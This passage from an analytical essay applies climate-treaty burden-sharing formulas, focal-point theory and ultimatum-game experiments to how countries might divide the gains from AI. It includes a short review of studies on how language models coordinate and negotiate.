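The exemption applies to individuals, so rich people in poor countries still count toward their country's capacity to pay. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 units, everyone in A has 0.045, ten people in B have 0.06 each, and everyone else in B is far below the threshold. B's average is also far below the threshold, but its ten rich people together have 0.4 units above it, compared with 5 for A. B would therefore have about 7% of the combined capacity to pay. An AI settlement could use this part of the index to decide who pays for a guaranteed floor, but not to divide the gains that remain.

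### Bargaining over one weight

Grandfathering and equal shares per person each have a serious drawback. Raupach and Davis point out that grandfathering would leave developing countries with little room to use more energy, while equal shares would require many rich countries to cut emissions extremely fast. They suggest a blend:

*s* = (1 − *w*) × *f*/*F* + *w* × *p*/*P*

The weight *w* runs from 0 (pure grandfathering) to 1 (equal shares per person). For AI, we can replace current emissions with current resources. A's share of the 1,000 units is then 900 − 700*w*.

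| Weight on population | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 725 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 450 |
| 0.75 | 375 | 625 |
| 1 | 200 | 800 |

A and B can bargain over *w* while A still believes that shares should follow property and B that they should follow population. Each change of 0.01 in *w* moves 7 units. Bargaining over *w* is easier than settling which principle is right, and either side can make a small concession without giving up its principle altogether.

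The blend simplifies bargaining among 193 countries because choosing one weight sets every country's share at once. A country that wants a larger share has to argue for a different weight for everyone. The blend helps little with only two parties, since they could bargain directly over A's share.

There is also a case for an intermediate weight. Under logarithmic utility, when *w* rises from 0 to 0.5, A loses 0.71 of a doubling and B gains 2.17 doublings. When *w* rises from 0.5 to 1, A loses another 1.46 and B gains only 0.83. Raupach and Davis find a similar pattern for emissions. Compared with grandfathering, equal weights would make North America cut emissions about 30% faster each year, while Africa's required rate would fall by about 70%. They call a blend the most viable option, but this is a judgement about what countries might accept, and the formula itself gives no reason to choose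 0.5.

Bargaining power still matters. If A could produce 700 units alone, it would reject any weight above about 0.29. An equal split of the surplus over today's holdings gives A 504 units, which corresponds to a weight of 0.57.

The parties also have to agree on what to blend with population. When Raupach and Davis replaced emissions with economic output, the shares changed only moderately, because rich countries have large shares of both. For AI, the choice of measure could matter more than the weight. At equal weights, the United States would get about 150 of the 1,000 units if the other measure were output at market exchange rates, and about 381 if it were AI computing power. If the other measure were output, China would get between 167 and 170 units at any weight, so it would have little reason to care about *w*.

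### Do negotiators choose the rules that suit them?

If every country picks the fairness rule that suits it best, their claims will total more than 100%. A would claim 90% of the units based on its wealth and B would claim 80% based on its population, for a total of 170%. The table shows the same problem among real negotiating blocs, using projections for 2020 from *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2007). The G77 is a bloc of about 130 developing countries.

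| | Population | Yearly emissions | Emissions since 1860 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 7% | 13% | 22% | 17% |
| United States | 4% | 21% | 27% | 19% |
| Russia | 2% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| G77 and China | 81% | 49% | 26% | 49% |
| Everyone else | 6% | 12% | 17% | 12% |

If each group claimed its population share or its share of yearly emissions, whichever was larger, the claims would total 132% of the quota. If each offered to pay the lowest of its shares in the last three columns, the offers would cover about 74% of the cost.

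To find out whether countries choose rules this way, Lange and colleagues emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy in 2004 and received 230 replies. They asked how strongly each of the four named blocs would support four rules: equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts, polluter pays and ability to pay. They then compared the answers with estimates of what each rule would cost each bloc in 2020. (The final version of the study appeared in 2010.)

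About 78% of respondents expected the EU to support polluter pays strongly, the cheapest rule for the EU, and 40% expected it to support equal emissions per person, the most expensive. Respondents expected the EU, Russia and the United States to give less support to rules that cost them more, and this relationship was statistically significant at the 1% level. It was not significant for the G77 and China.

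The United States fits the pattern less well. Ability to pay was its cheapest rule, but only 30% of respondents expected the country to strongly support that rule, while 61% expected it to support equal percentage cuts. Ability to pay looked cheap only because forecasters expected the American share of world output to fall by 2020.

The study measures what people thought governments wanted, which may differ from what governments said or did. It also has only four cost estimates for each bloc, one per rule, so some other difference between the rules could explain the results. It is still useful evidence that insiders saw fairness arguments as tools. They also judged their own side more generously. Among EU respondents, 97% said material self-interest played an important part in the position of the G77 and China, compared with only 75% of respondents from the G77 and China.

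A party can even gain by promoting a rule that would give it less than its bargaining power would. In Lange and colleagues' 2007 model, a fairness argument pulls each party towards the share the rule prescribes. Let α be the share a party would get from bargaining power alone, and σ its share under the rule. A little support for the rule helps the party if its σ − α is higher than the average across all parties, weighted by their power, which is possible even when its σ − α is negative.

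Suppose power alone would give three parties 60%, 30% and 10%, and a fairness rule would give them 20%, 25% and 55%. The second party's share is 5 points lower under the rule, but the average change, weighted by the power shares, is a loss of 21 points, so the second party gains from promoting the rule. The rule weakens the strongest party so much that both of the others can take some of its share. Similarly, a country with a modest AI industry might promote equal shares per person because the United States would lose more from them.

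Delegates seem more willing to compromise when they can choose a mixture of rules. *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules among Heterogeneous Parties* (Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler, 2014) describes a 2012 survey in which participants in climate conferences divided 100 points among seven rules and an "other" category. Fewer than 3% of the 329 people who gave usable answers put all their points on one rule. The largest average weights went to polluter-pays rules based on current emissions (19%) and on emissions since 1990 (19%), followed by ability to pay (14%).

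Some of the answers went against self-interest. EU delegates gave equal emissions per person 20% of their points on average, more than delegates from developing countries did, although the rule would be costly for Europe. However, delegates gave up nothing by allocating points on a questionnaire. Also, four of the seven rules were versions of paying for emissions, which may have raised the total weight delegates gave to responsibility.

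### What did governments agree to?

Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Supporters of almost any formula can cite this phrase.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for richer countries. Kesternich and colleagues report that many negotiators first wanted the same percentage cut for everyone, but opposition grew and the talks turned to separate national targets. The chairman then proposed a number for each country, based on what he knew of its position, to reach an overall cut of about 5% from 1990 levels. Several of these numbers changed before the talks ended.

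| | Chairman's proposal | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −8% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | −5% | −6% |
| Russia | −5% | 0% |
| Norway | +5% | +1% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |

The national targets in the Kyoto Protocol came from bargaining, and no single formula would produce them. Not all of them lasted, since the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada later withdrew. An early draft would have let countries agree on the total first and divide it later, but they refused to ratify anything before they knew their own obligations.

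Formulas were more useful inside the EU, which had to divide its joint target among its members. The Dutch presidency proposed equal emissions per person for the domestic sector, grandfathering for heavy industry and quotas for renewable energy in electricity. The final shares differed from those the method implied, but negotiators found it a helpful starting point. An AI settlement could also use different rules for different goods, such as dividing income by population and existing data centres by present holdings.

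The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with targets that each country sets for itself. Each country also explains why it considers its target fair. Yann Robiou du Pont and Malte Meinshausen calculated in 2018 that the pledges for 2030 added up to about what the world would emit if every country followed whichever of five sharing formulas allowed it the most emissions. All five were designed to keep warming well below 2°C if all countries followed the same one, but letting each country pick its favorite could lead to about 2.3°C by 2100.

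Governments also left the shares open when they set a new climate finance goal in Baku in November 2024. Rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, which the agreement includes only as a wider goal for public and private finance combined. Because the agreement doesn't specify what each rich country owes, a government can support the total without accepting any particular share of it.

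In July 2025, the International Court of Justice limited this freedom somewhat. It concluded in an advisory opinion that a country's climate target must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that a country which breaches its obligations may have to compensate those it harms. The opinion isn't binding and contains no formula for shares.

The same gap could easily open in an AI settlement. Suppose A and B agree to spend 100 units on a worldwide floor, but each chooses its own contribution. If A offers 20 units because it has 20% of the people, and B offers 10 because it has 10% of the wealth, each can defend its offer as fair, but the fund will be 70 units short. They would be safer agreeing on the total and the shares together.

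### How AI differs from the atmosphere

Nobody made the atmosphere, so it is hard to argue that a country earned a larger right to pollute it. AI companies can say they built their systems, even if they relied on shared knowledge. Climate formulas therefore suit unowned resources, such as sunlight in space, better than a company's software.

Giving a country a smaller share of the gains from AI may also reduce the total gains by weakening incentives. The global carbon quota doesn't shrink when one country gets less of it, because its size depends on physics and on how much warming people will accept.

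The polluter-pays rule has no obvious counterpart for gains, because owning a successful AI company doesn't necessarily harm anyone. The rule could apply to the losses AI causes, such as the cost of retraining workers, but those might be small compared with the gains.

The largest difference is that access to AI can be cut off, whereas a country that does nothing about climate change still benefits when others cut their emissions. Every country therefore has a reason to let others pay for the cuts, but poor countries also have some leverage, because they can burn coal without anyone's permission and rich countries need them to stop. With AI, B has little leverage unless A needs something from it.

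B's bargaining position may therefore be worse than that of developing countries in climate talks, and even they have never won equal emissions per person. But a settlement that makes both sides much richer should be easier to sign than one that requires both to pay. A could also enforce a deal over AI by withholding access from anyone who breaks it, but only parties that control AI could do this.

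### Sharing the seabed and marine genes

Rules for deep-sea mining may be a closer match, since they divide gains. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind" and created an authority to manage them and share the benefits. The United States and other industrial countries objected to several terms. A 1994 agreement removed some terms, including mining companies' duty to transfer technology to the authority's own mining arm, but the United States still hasn't joined the convention. By the end of 2025, no commercial mining had started under the authority, so there was no mining revenue to share.

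The convention also has a formula for what a country pays on oil, gas and minerals extracted from the parts of its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. The country pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It pays 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth. A similar schedule for AI would let investors recover some of their costs before they began to pay. At 7%, it would raise 70 units from 1,000, enough to give everyone in the running example more than the average person in A has today.

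A newer treaty, in force since January 2026, covers genetic material from the high seas and the digital data derived from it. As with AI, it is hard to trace how much of a product's value came from any one source, and many people can use the same data at once. The treaty requires countries to share samples and data, and it creates a fund. Until the treaty's members choose another method, each developed country pays the fund a yearly amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. Poorer countries therefore don't have to wait for a profitable drug before the fund receives money, but a hugely profitable drug wouldn't increase the payments unless the members changed the formula.

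## How do obvious splits settle a bargain without agreement on fairness?

The governments at Kyoto agreed on targets without ever agreeing on a fair formula. Five of the seven targets listed above were within three percentage points of what the chairman had proposed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how a suggestion like the chairman's can settle a bargain even if nobody thinks it especially fair.

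### Expecting what the other side expects

Schelling begins with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. They will probably meet if one place is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious. Economists call such a solution a focal point. It usually has to be unique as well as prominent, so the lost-and-found desk is a good choice only if the store has just one.

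Bargainers have a similar problem even when they can talk. With today's holdings as the fallbacks, almost any split would leave both A and B better off. Suppose they are about to agree on 600 for A. A could hold out for 610, because B would rather lose 10 units than the whole deal, but B could insist that A take 590 for the same reason. Each side will stop only where it expects the other to stand firm, and an obvious number gives both sides such a point. Schelling points out that a negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can stand firm there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep retreating.

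The Nash demand game is a simple version of the last step in Nash's model, without the talking. A and B each write down a claim. If the claims add up to 1,000 units or less, each side gets what it claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 1,000 is an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own claim. If B claims 100, A's best claim is 900, and if B claims 800, A's best claim is 200.

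Each side therefore has to predict what the other will claim. Suppose A thinks it deserves 900 units but expects B to claim either 500 or 100. A gets more on average by claiming 900 than by claiming 500 only if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that B will claim 100.

When Schelling gave 40 people a $100 version of this game, 36 of them claimed $50. But an equal split isn't always the obvious answer. He also asked people to imagine that two taxpayers with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating. Of 16 people, 12 divided it in proportion to income, into $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending, most people chose an equal split instead. His experiments were small and informal, but later researchers ran more careful tests.

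### When the obvious answer favours one side

People are good at finding focal points when they don't care which answer they agree on. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) studied such games, and a survey, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), reports that other researchers have widely replicated and extended the early results. Coordination is harder when each side prefers a different answer.

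Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), had pairs of people choose between two options without communicating. In one set of games, which Isoni and colleagues describe, the options were labelled X and Y, and most people treated X as the obvious choice. If both players chose the same option, one got $5 and the other got the larger payoff in the table, with X favouring one player and Y the other. If they chose differently, they got nothing.

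| Larger payoff | Players choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal payoffs) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make people do worse than chance, since two people who each tossed a coin would match half the time. In that version, players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than their partners were. With larger differences, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more. Parravano and Poulsen broadly replicated these results in 2015 with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large. Higher stakes made people follow the label more often, but only when the payoffs were equal.

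Obvious cues worked better when people claimed objects instead of choosing between ready-made outcomes. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed pairs of players a grid with valuable discs and a base for each player. Each player privately claimed discs, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games with two discs, each disc was closer to a different player's base, which suggested a natural division, while in others the positions suggested no division. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to earn.

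| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | No such cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

The cue helped less as the discs became more unequal, and its effect in the last row was not statistically significant.

Competing preferences were a bigger obstacle to agreement than inequality. In another experiment, the same player got more wherever the pair agreed, so the two had nothing to compete over. Pairs agreed more often in this game than when each player preferred a different outcome, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. If the same is true of AI settlements, the parties may coordinate fairly easily when every obvious split favours A, but have more trouble when one favours A and another favours B.

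None of these players could talk to each other, but governments can. In a 2014 experiment, pairs had 90 seconds to make and revise their claims on screen. They rarely left any money unclaimed, and they made their payoffs as equal as they could without doing so. The positions of the discs mattered only when several divisions did equally well on both counts. This counts against Schelling's view that arbitrary cues also strongly influence open negotiations. His argument is more plausible near a deadline. An article from the American Economic Association explains that each side then has to decide at the last second how aggressive to be.

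*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) reports similar results from a more recent test of silent bargaining. It found that most of the sensible claims fitted the most equal division that wasted nothing, and that players were more likely to claim discs near them. Some players did not use the advantage the layout gave them.

### How a split becomes customary

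A split can also become obvious because other people already use it. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied 935 contracts from 1995 under which Illinois tenants gave landowners a share of the crop as rent. More than 90% gave the tenant either half or two thirds. In northern Illinois, about 95% of contracts split the crop equally. In the south, where the soil is generally poorer, 54% gave the tenant two thirds and 31% gave the tenant three fifths.

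Poorer soil may explain why southern tenants get more, but it can't explain why the shares are so uniform. The best farms in a county were often nearly twice as productive as the worst, yet almost every farm in a typical northern county used the same split. Young and Burke suggest that simple fractions spare the two sides a long argument that could damage their relationship. Once a split is standard in an area, people also come to expect it and think it fair. In Young and Burke's model, landowners and tenants occasionally renegotiate, weighing both what they would earn and what their neighbours do. This produces patches of nearly identical contracts, with sudden changes at the borders.

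These customs affect how much people earn. A companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, finds that tenants on better land earn considerably more. They get a fixed fraction of the extra crop without doing extra work, although the landowner would ordinarily collect that gain as rent.

Governments follow precedents too. Schelling notes that several Middle Eastern oil agreements converged on a 50–50 split of royalties within a few years of the Second World War. Countries also considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, the wartime relief agency, before settling on 1% of national output. The United States had preferred that formula from the start, so the result may reflect American power as well as the appeal of a round number.

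The first AI settlements could likewise influence later ones. Altman and Anthropic have both proposed setting aside 5% of a company's stock, though for different funds, and Sanders proposed 50%. If several companies adopted 5%, a government that asked the next one for 8% would have to explain why that company should give more than the others.

### Which splits would stand out for AI?

A and B have three obvious splits to consider: half each (500–500), equal shares per person (200–800), and today's proportions (900–100). Few people would think of 504–496, which divides the surplus equally, or 590–410, the Nash solution under logarithmic utility, without doing the calculation.

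The table applies the main candidates to the whole world, using the population, output and computing figures given earlier.

| Division of 1,000 units | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each for the two leading powers | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Equal shares per state | 5 | 5 | 990 |
| Equal shares per person | 42 | 170 | 788 |
| In proportion to output at exchange rates | 257 | 167 | 575 |
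| In proportion to AI computing power | 720 | about 100 | about 180 |
| 5% for everyone else, the rest split equally | 475 | 475 | 50 |
| 50% for everyone else, the rest split equally | 250 | 250 | 500 |

An even split would be an easy answer for two governments negotiating alone, but a much less natural one at the United Nations. Equal shares per person and equal shares per state each have one simple version, apart from small disagreements over population figures. "Keep today's shares" is less clear, because the United States would get almost three times as much if shares were measured by computing power rather than output. In Schelling's tests, people given a map with many houses and one crossroads chose to meet at the crossroads. Negotiators might similarly avoid dividing by current ownership because there are too many ways to measure it.

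A focal point also has to give each side more than its fallback. If A could produce 700 units alone, it would refuse both half each and equal shares per person, leaving 900–100 as the only one of the three candidates. B would still accept it, since 100 units is more than the 1 it has. As A's fallback rises, the splits that favour B are the first to become unacceptable.

The leading powers might divide some gains without negotiating. Robert Sugden, an economist who worked on many of the experiments above, gave the AEA two possible Cold War precedents. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Sugden suggested that the two powers may have tacitly agreed that each would give way in the other's sphere of influence. Two AI powers could divide foreign markets by region in the same way, though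 the people living in those regions would have no say.

### Two obvious splits can be worse than one

A second focal point can cause trouble, as Mehta, Starmer and Sugden show in a 1992 experiment that Isoni and colleagues also describe. Two players received four cards each. Between them they held all four aces, which were worth £10 together and nothing apart. Each player then demanded a share of the £10 under the rules of the demand game.

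When each player had two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, the cards also suggested a split of £7.50 and £2.50. About half the players in each role still demanded £5, but 33% of those with one ace demanded only £2.50, while 36% of those with three aces demanded £6 or £7.50. If we pair these demands at random, at least 17% of pairs get nothing because the player with three aces asks for £6 or more and the other for £5. In another 17%, the players ask for £5 and £2.50, leaving £2.50 unclaimed.

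A and B could make the same mistake without bluffing if A expects shares to follow wealth and B expects them to follow population. Even if both saw an equal split as the natural compromise, and each had only a 20% chance of insisting on its preferred rule, they would fail to agree 36% of the time. In the demand game they would then get nothing, but real governments could resume talks or start fighting.

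What seems obvious can depend on what people know. In experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues, two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If one player could win $20 and the other $5, equal tickets would give them 50 each, but equal expected winnings would give 20 tickets to the first player and 80 to the second. Agreements tended towards equal tickets when the player with the smaller prize didn't know both values, and towards equal expected winnings when that player did. If A hid how much it expected to earn from AI, B might similarly settle for an equal division of something worth far more to A.

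Culture can also matter. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave American and Indian participants a choice of two unequal outcomes and an equal one. Indian participants were more likely to follow a cue that pointed to an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly when the cue pointed to the equal one.

Parties can also try to make their favourite split the obvious one. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players preferred different outcomes and got nothing unless they coordinated. They reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time when neither had a special role, and 96% of the time when only the first player could send a non-binding message. In an AI negotiation, however, both A and B could announce a plan.

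A party that dislikes the obvious split can instead bring up other considerations until the split no longer stands out, as Schelling did by adding details to his tax example. If negotiators were moving towards equal shares per person, A could raise investment, risk and past spending on research. If both sides went back to half each because of the confusion, A's share would rise from 200 units to 500.

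### Do language models settle on the same splits?

Companies and governments may leave some of their bargaining to AI agents, which may not converge on the splits people would choose. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice coordination questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose central options, whereas people relied more on shared culture.

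More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option from a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family coordinated better with each other, and different models did better when the researchers told them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans. The main tests used open models well behind today's best systems, so newer models may behave differently.

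Aharon and colleagues also tested two sizes of GPT-oss on a version of the disc game, using recorded choices from human players. In this version, both players lost a fifth of a disc's value if they disagreed over it. Both models earned an average of 28.5 points, but the humans averaged 32.0 with the larger model and only 18.8 with the smaller one, because the larger model avoided more disputes. Prompting the larger model to be greedy reduced its own average slightly, to 27.3.

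Other work suggests that models don't reliably choose equal division, and that it isn't always a good choice when they do. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over resources for projects with different needs. Both models asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, with rates ranging from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Almost half of those rounds ended worse than the pair could have achieved. The models often split a resource equally without finding out what the other model needed.

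*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) has models play a demand game over one dollar for five rounds. In one sample exchange, the players first ask for 40 and 50 cents, which leaves 10 cents unclaimed. In the next round they ask for 45 and 75 cents, which adds up to more than a dollar. Models can therefore miss an even split even in a game this simple, though we can't tell from one exchange how often they do.

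The choice of model could therefore affect whether A and B reach a deal. If both used models from the same family, their agents might agree more easily, but possibly on a split that neither population would have thought of. If they used different models, each agent might confidently expect a different split. Before the talks begin, both governments could reduce these risks by telling their agents which splits to consider.

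## Do people turn down gains they think are unfairly shared?

A party can fully understand an offer, expect nothing better, and still refuse it because it seems unfair. If A offered B 10 of the 1,000 units, B's people would become ten times as rich as they are now, but they would know that A was keeping 990. Economists have studied this kind of choice for more than forty years with a simple experiment.

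### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. Both get the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. The players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks, and proposers offered 36.7% on average. One responder turned down an offer of 1.20 marks out of 4.

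Later experiments had similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4%, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), a survey, reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40–50%. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

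A generous offer can therefore be in the proposer's own interest. Suppose A makes B a single offer, and B's chance of accepting rises steadily from 0% at an offer of nothing to 100% at an offer of 400 units. If A offers 100, B has a 25% chance of accepting, and A gets about 232 units on average, counting the 9 it keeps if B refuses. If A offers 400, it gets 600 for certain.

Offers vary a lot between places. Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average, while participants in one Japanese experiment offered 51%. Most studies test only one city in each country, so these gaps may not reflect national culture. One comparison found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped the results by region, they found no significant differences in offers, although Asian responders refused more often than American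 ones. A country's income, inequality and level of trust did not predict how its people played. A negotiator would be unwise to assume that people in poorer countries will settle for less.

### Do people refuse when the stakes are huge?

Half of the experiments in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data involved $10 or less. Andersen and colleagues point out that many people might refuse 1% of $10, but few would refuse 1% of $10 million. The gains from AI would be closer to the second case, so it matters whether refusals disappear as the amount grows.

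Early tests found that larger sums reduced refusals less than one might expect. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999) reports an experiment in Indonesia in which the largest sum was three times what the average participant spent in a month. As the sum grew, responders became more willing to accept any given percentage, but some still refused. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer refusals with larger sums, but the effect was small. Starting from the average experiment, increasing the total by 48% reduced refusals only as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. Someone who gets 40% gains far more money from the first change than from the second, so responders seem to care a great deal about their share.

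Most proposers in these experiments made fairly generous offers, so researchers saw few responders being offered a small share of a large sum. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) addressed this problem in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* by nudging proposers in villages in Northeast India towards low offers. The pairs divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410). The largest sum was about a year's income.

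*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary, reports that responders in ultimatum games refused more than a quarter of offers when about a month's income was at stake, but 1 in 24 when a year's income was at stake. At the higher stakes, a responder offered a tenth of the money would have had to give up about a month's income to punish the proposer by refusing.

With only 24 games at the highest stakes, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. But these games are still the best evidence on what people do when an unfair offer could change their lives, and they suggest that most would take the money. In the running example, an offer of 100 units would be a hundred times what B has, a proportionally much larger gain than any villager's.

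This makes a deal more likely, but it also weakens B's bargaining position. If A expects only a 1 in 24 chance of refusal, it has no selfish reason to be generous, because offering 100 leaves it with about 863 units on average, compared with the 600 it gets by offering 400.

The Indian proposers offered smaller percentages as the stakes rose, though the amounts of money increased. Other proposers mostly haven't lowered their percentages. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) analysed 31 studies of ultimatum games and a related game in which the responder can't refuse. In ultimatum games, the stakes had almost no effect on the percentage offered, with an average difference of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation between high and low stakes. Since the experimenters in India had encouraged low offers, their study is better evidence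 about how responders react than about what proposers would offer on their own.

### Why do people refuse?

One explanation is that people dislike having less than others. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put this into a formula in "A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation" (1999). For a responder who gets *y* while the proposer gets a larger amount *x*, the value of the deal is

*y* − α(*x* − *y*)

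where α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind. Refusing gives both players zero, so the responder accepts only if the share offered is at least α/(1 + 2α). Someone with α = 0.5 refuses anything below 25%. Someone with α = 1 refuses anything below a third. To accept 100 units out of 1,000, B would need an α of 0.125 or less (ignoring the small amounts that A and B already have).

This condition doesn't include the size of the total, so the formula predicts the same refusals over a day's wages as over a year's. The Indian results contradict that. If responders instead valued punishing an unfair proposer at a fixed amount, say $2, refusals should have almost vanished before the stakes reached a month's income. Responders seem to care about both the share and the amount, with the amount outweighing the share only when it is very large.

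Another explanation is that people punish bad intentions. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in "On the Nature of Fair Behavior" (2003). Proposers could offer 2 of 10 points and keep 8, or choose one alternative, which differed between games.

| The proposer's alternative to 8 for itself and 2 for the responder | Responders refusing the 8–2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for itself and 8 for the responder | 27% |
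| None | 18% |
| 10 for itself and nothing for the responder | 9% |

The four refusal rates differ even though the amounts on offer were the same, so responders cared about more than the amounts. They were most likely to refuse when the proposer had passed up an equal split. But 18% refused even when the proposer had no choice, so some people object to inequality itself. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept lower offers from a random device than from a person who stands to gain.

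An AI settlement that gives A 900 units could therefore provoke more anger if A had rejected an even split than if no other split had been possible. This gives A a reason to claim that it can't accept any other split, perhaps because its legislature would refuse to ratify one. B has a reason to propose an even split early, so that A has to reject it openly.

People may also refuse in order to build a reputation. If B accepts 100 units now, A may offer the same percentage next time. If refusing once would persuade A to offer 400 in a later negotiation of the same size, B would lose 100 units now and gain 300 more later. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because people refuse unfair offers even when they are anonymous and will never meet the other person again. They may be following a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where others remember how they responded.

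Countries remember past dealings for longer than strangers in a laboratory do, so reputation probably matters more to them. Reputation would matter less in a single settlement that divided most of the future gains, because little would be left to bargain over afterwards.

### When both sides think they are being fair

The ultimatum game shows how people respond to an offer they consider unfair, but in real negotiations each side may sincerely believe its own proposal is the fair one. In the lottery-ticket experiments described earlier, for example, a player who could win $20 might favour an equal split of the tickets, while an opponent who could win only $5 might favour equal expected winnings.

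In "The Role of Information in Bargaining" (1982), Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan varied whether neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both players knew both prizes. In half of the eight conditions, it was common knowledge who had been told what. This information affected both whether the players agreed and how they divided the tickets. Talks failed more often when players couldn't be sure what their opponent knew. In those conditions, a $20 player couldn't tell whether an opponent who demanded equal expected winnings had seen both prizes or was bluffing.

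A and B could have the same problem. If B's intelligence agencies learned that A expects to earn far more from AI than it admits, B would demand a larger share, but A might treat the demand as a bluff. Publishing credible estimates of the gains would keep talks from failing for this reason, though it would also strengthen B's case for a larger share.

People tend to find the principle that favours them more convincing, even when both sides have the same information. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review a series of experiments on this in "Explaining Bargaining Impasse" (1997). Pairs of students read the same evidence from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. One student took the motorcyclist's side and the other the driver's. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and delay cost them both money. If they didn't settle, a real judge's decision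 determined the payment. Before negotiating, they had tried to predict that decision for a bonus.

| | Gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned their role before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| Learned their role after reading | $6,936 | 6% |

The only difference between the groups was when they learned which side they were on. Students who knew their side before reading the evidence seem to have interpreted it in their own favour. Since they had a financial reason to predict the judge accurately, they were probably fooling themselves as well as their opponents.

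In another experiment, asking each student to list the weaknesses in their own case before the talks reduced the share of talks that failed from 35% to 4%. Negotiators on AI could try this simple remedy, but governments might not want to put the weaknesses of their case in writing.

There is similar evidence from real negotiations. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked the leaders of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which neighbouring districts were comparable to their own. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions named than in those the boards named. A district where this gap was $1,000 was about 49% more likely to have a strike than one with no gap. This is only a correlation, and a bitter dispute might lead both sides to choose more one-sided comparisons. Choosing which districts to compare is very similar to choosing whether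 AI shares should follow population, output or computing power. The surveys of climate negotiators described earlier are consistent with these findings.

### Earned claims that no longer fit

In most ultimatum experiments, the experimenter provides the money, so neither player has earned it. Proposers offer less when they feel they have earned their position. Güth and Kocher describe experiments that auctioned the two roles. The role of proposer cost about twice as much as the role of responder, and proposers then offered about a third of the total, in line with the prices. There were hardly any equal splits. Giving the proposer's role to people who had scored well on a quiz also made equal splits less common.

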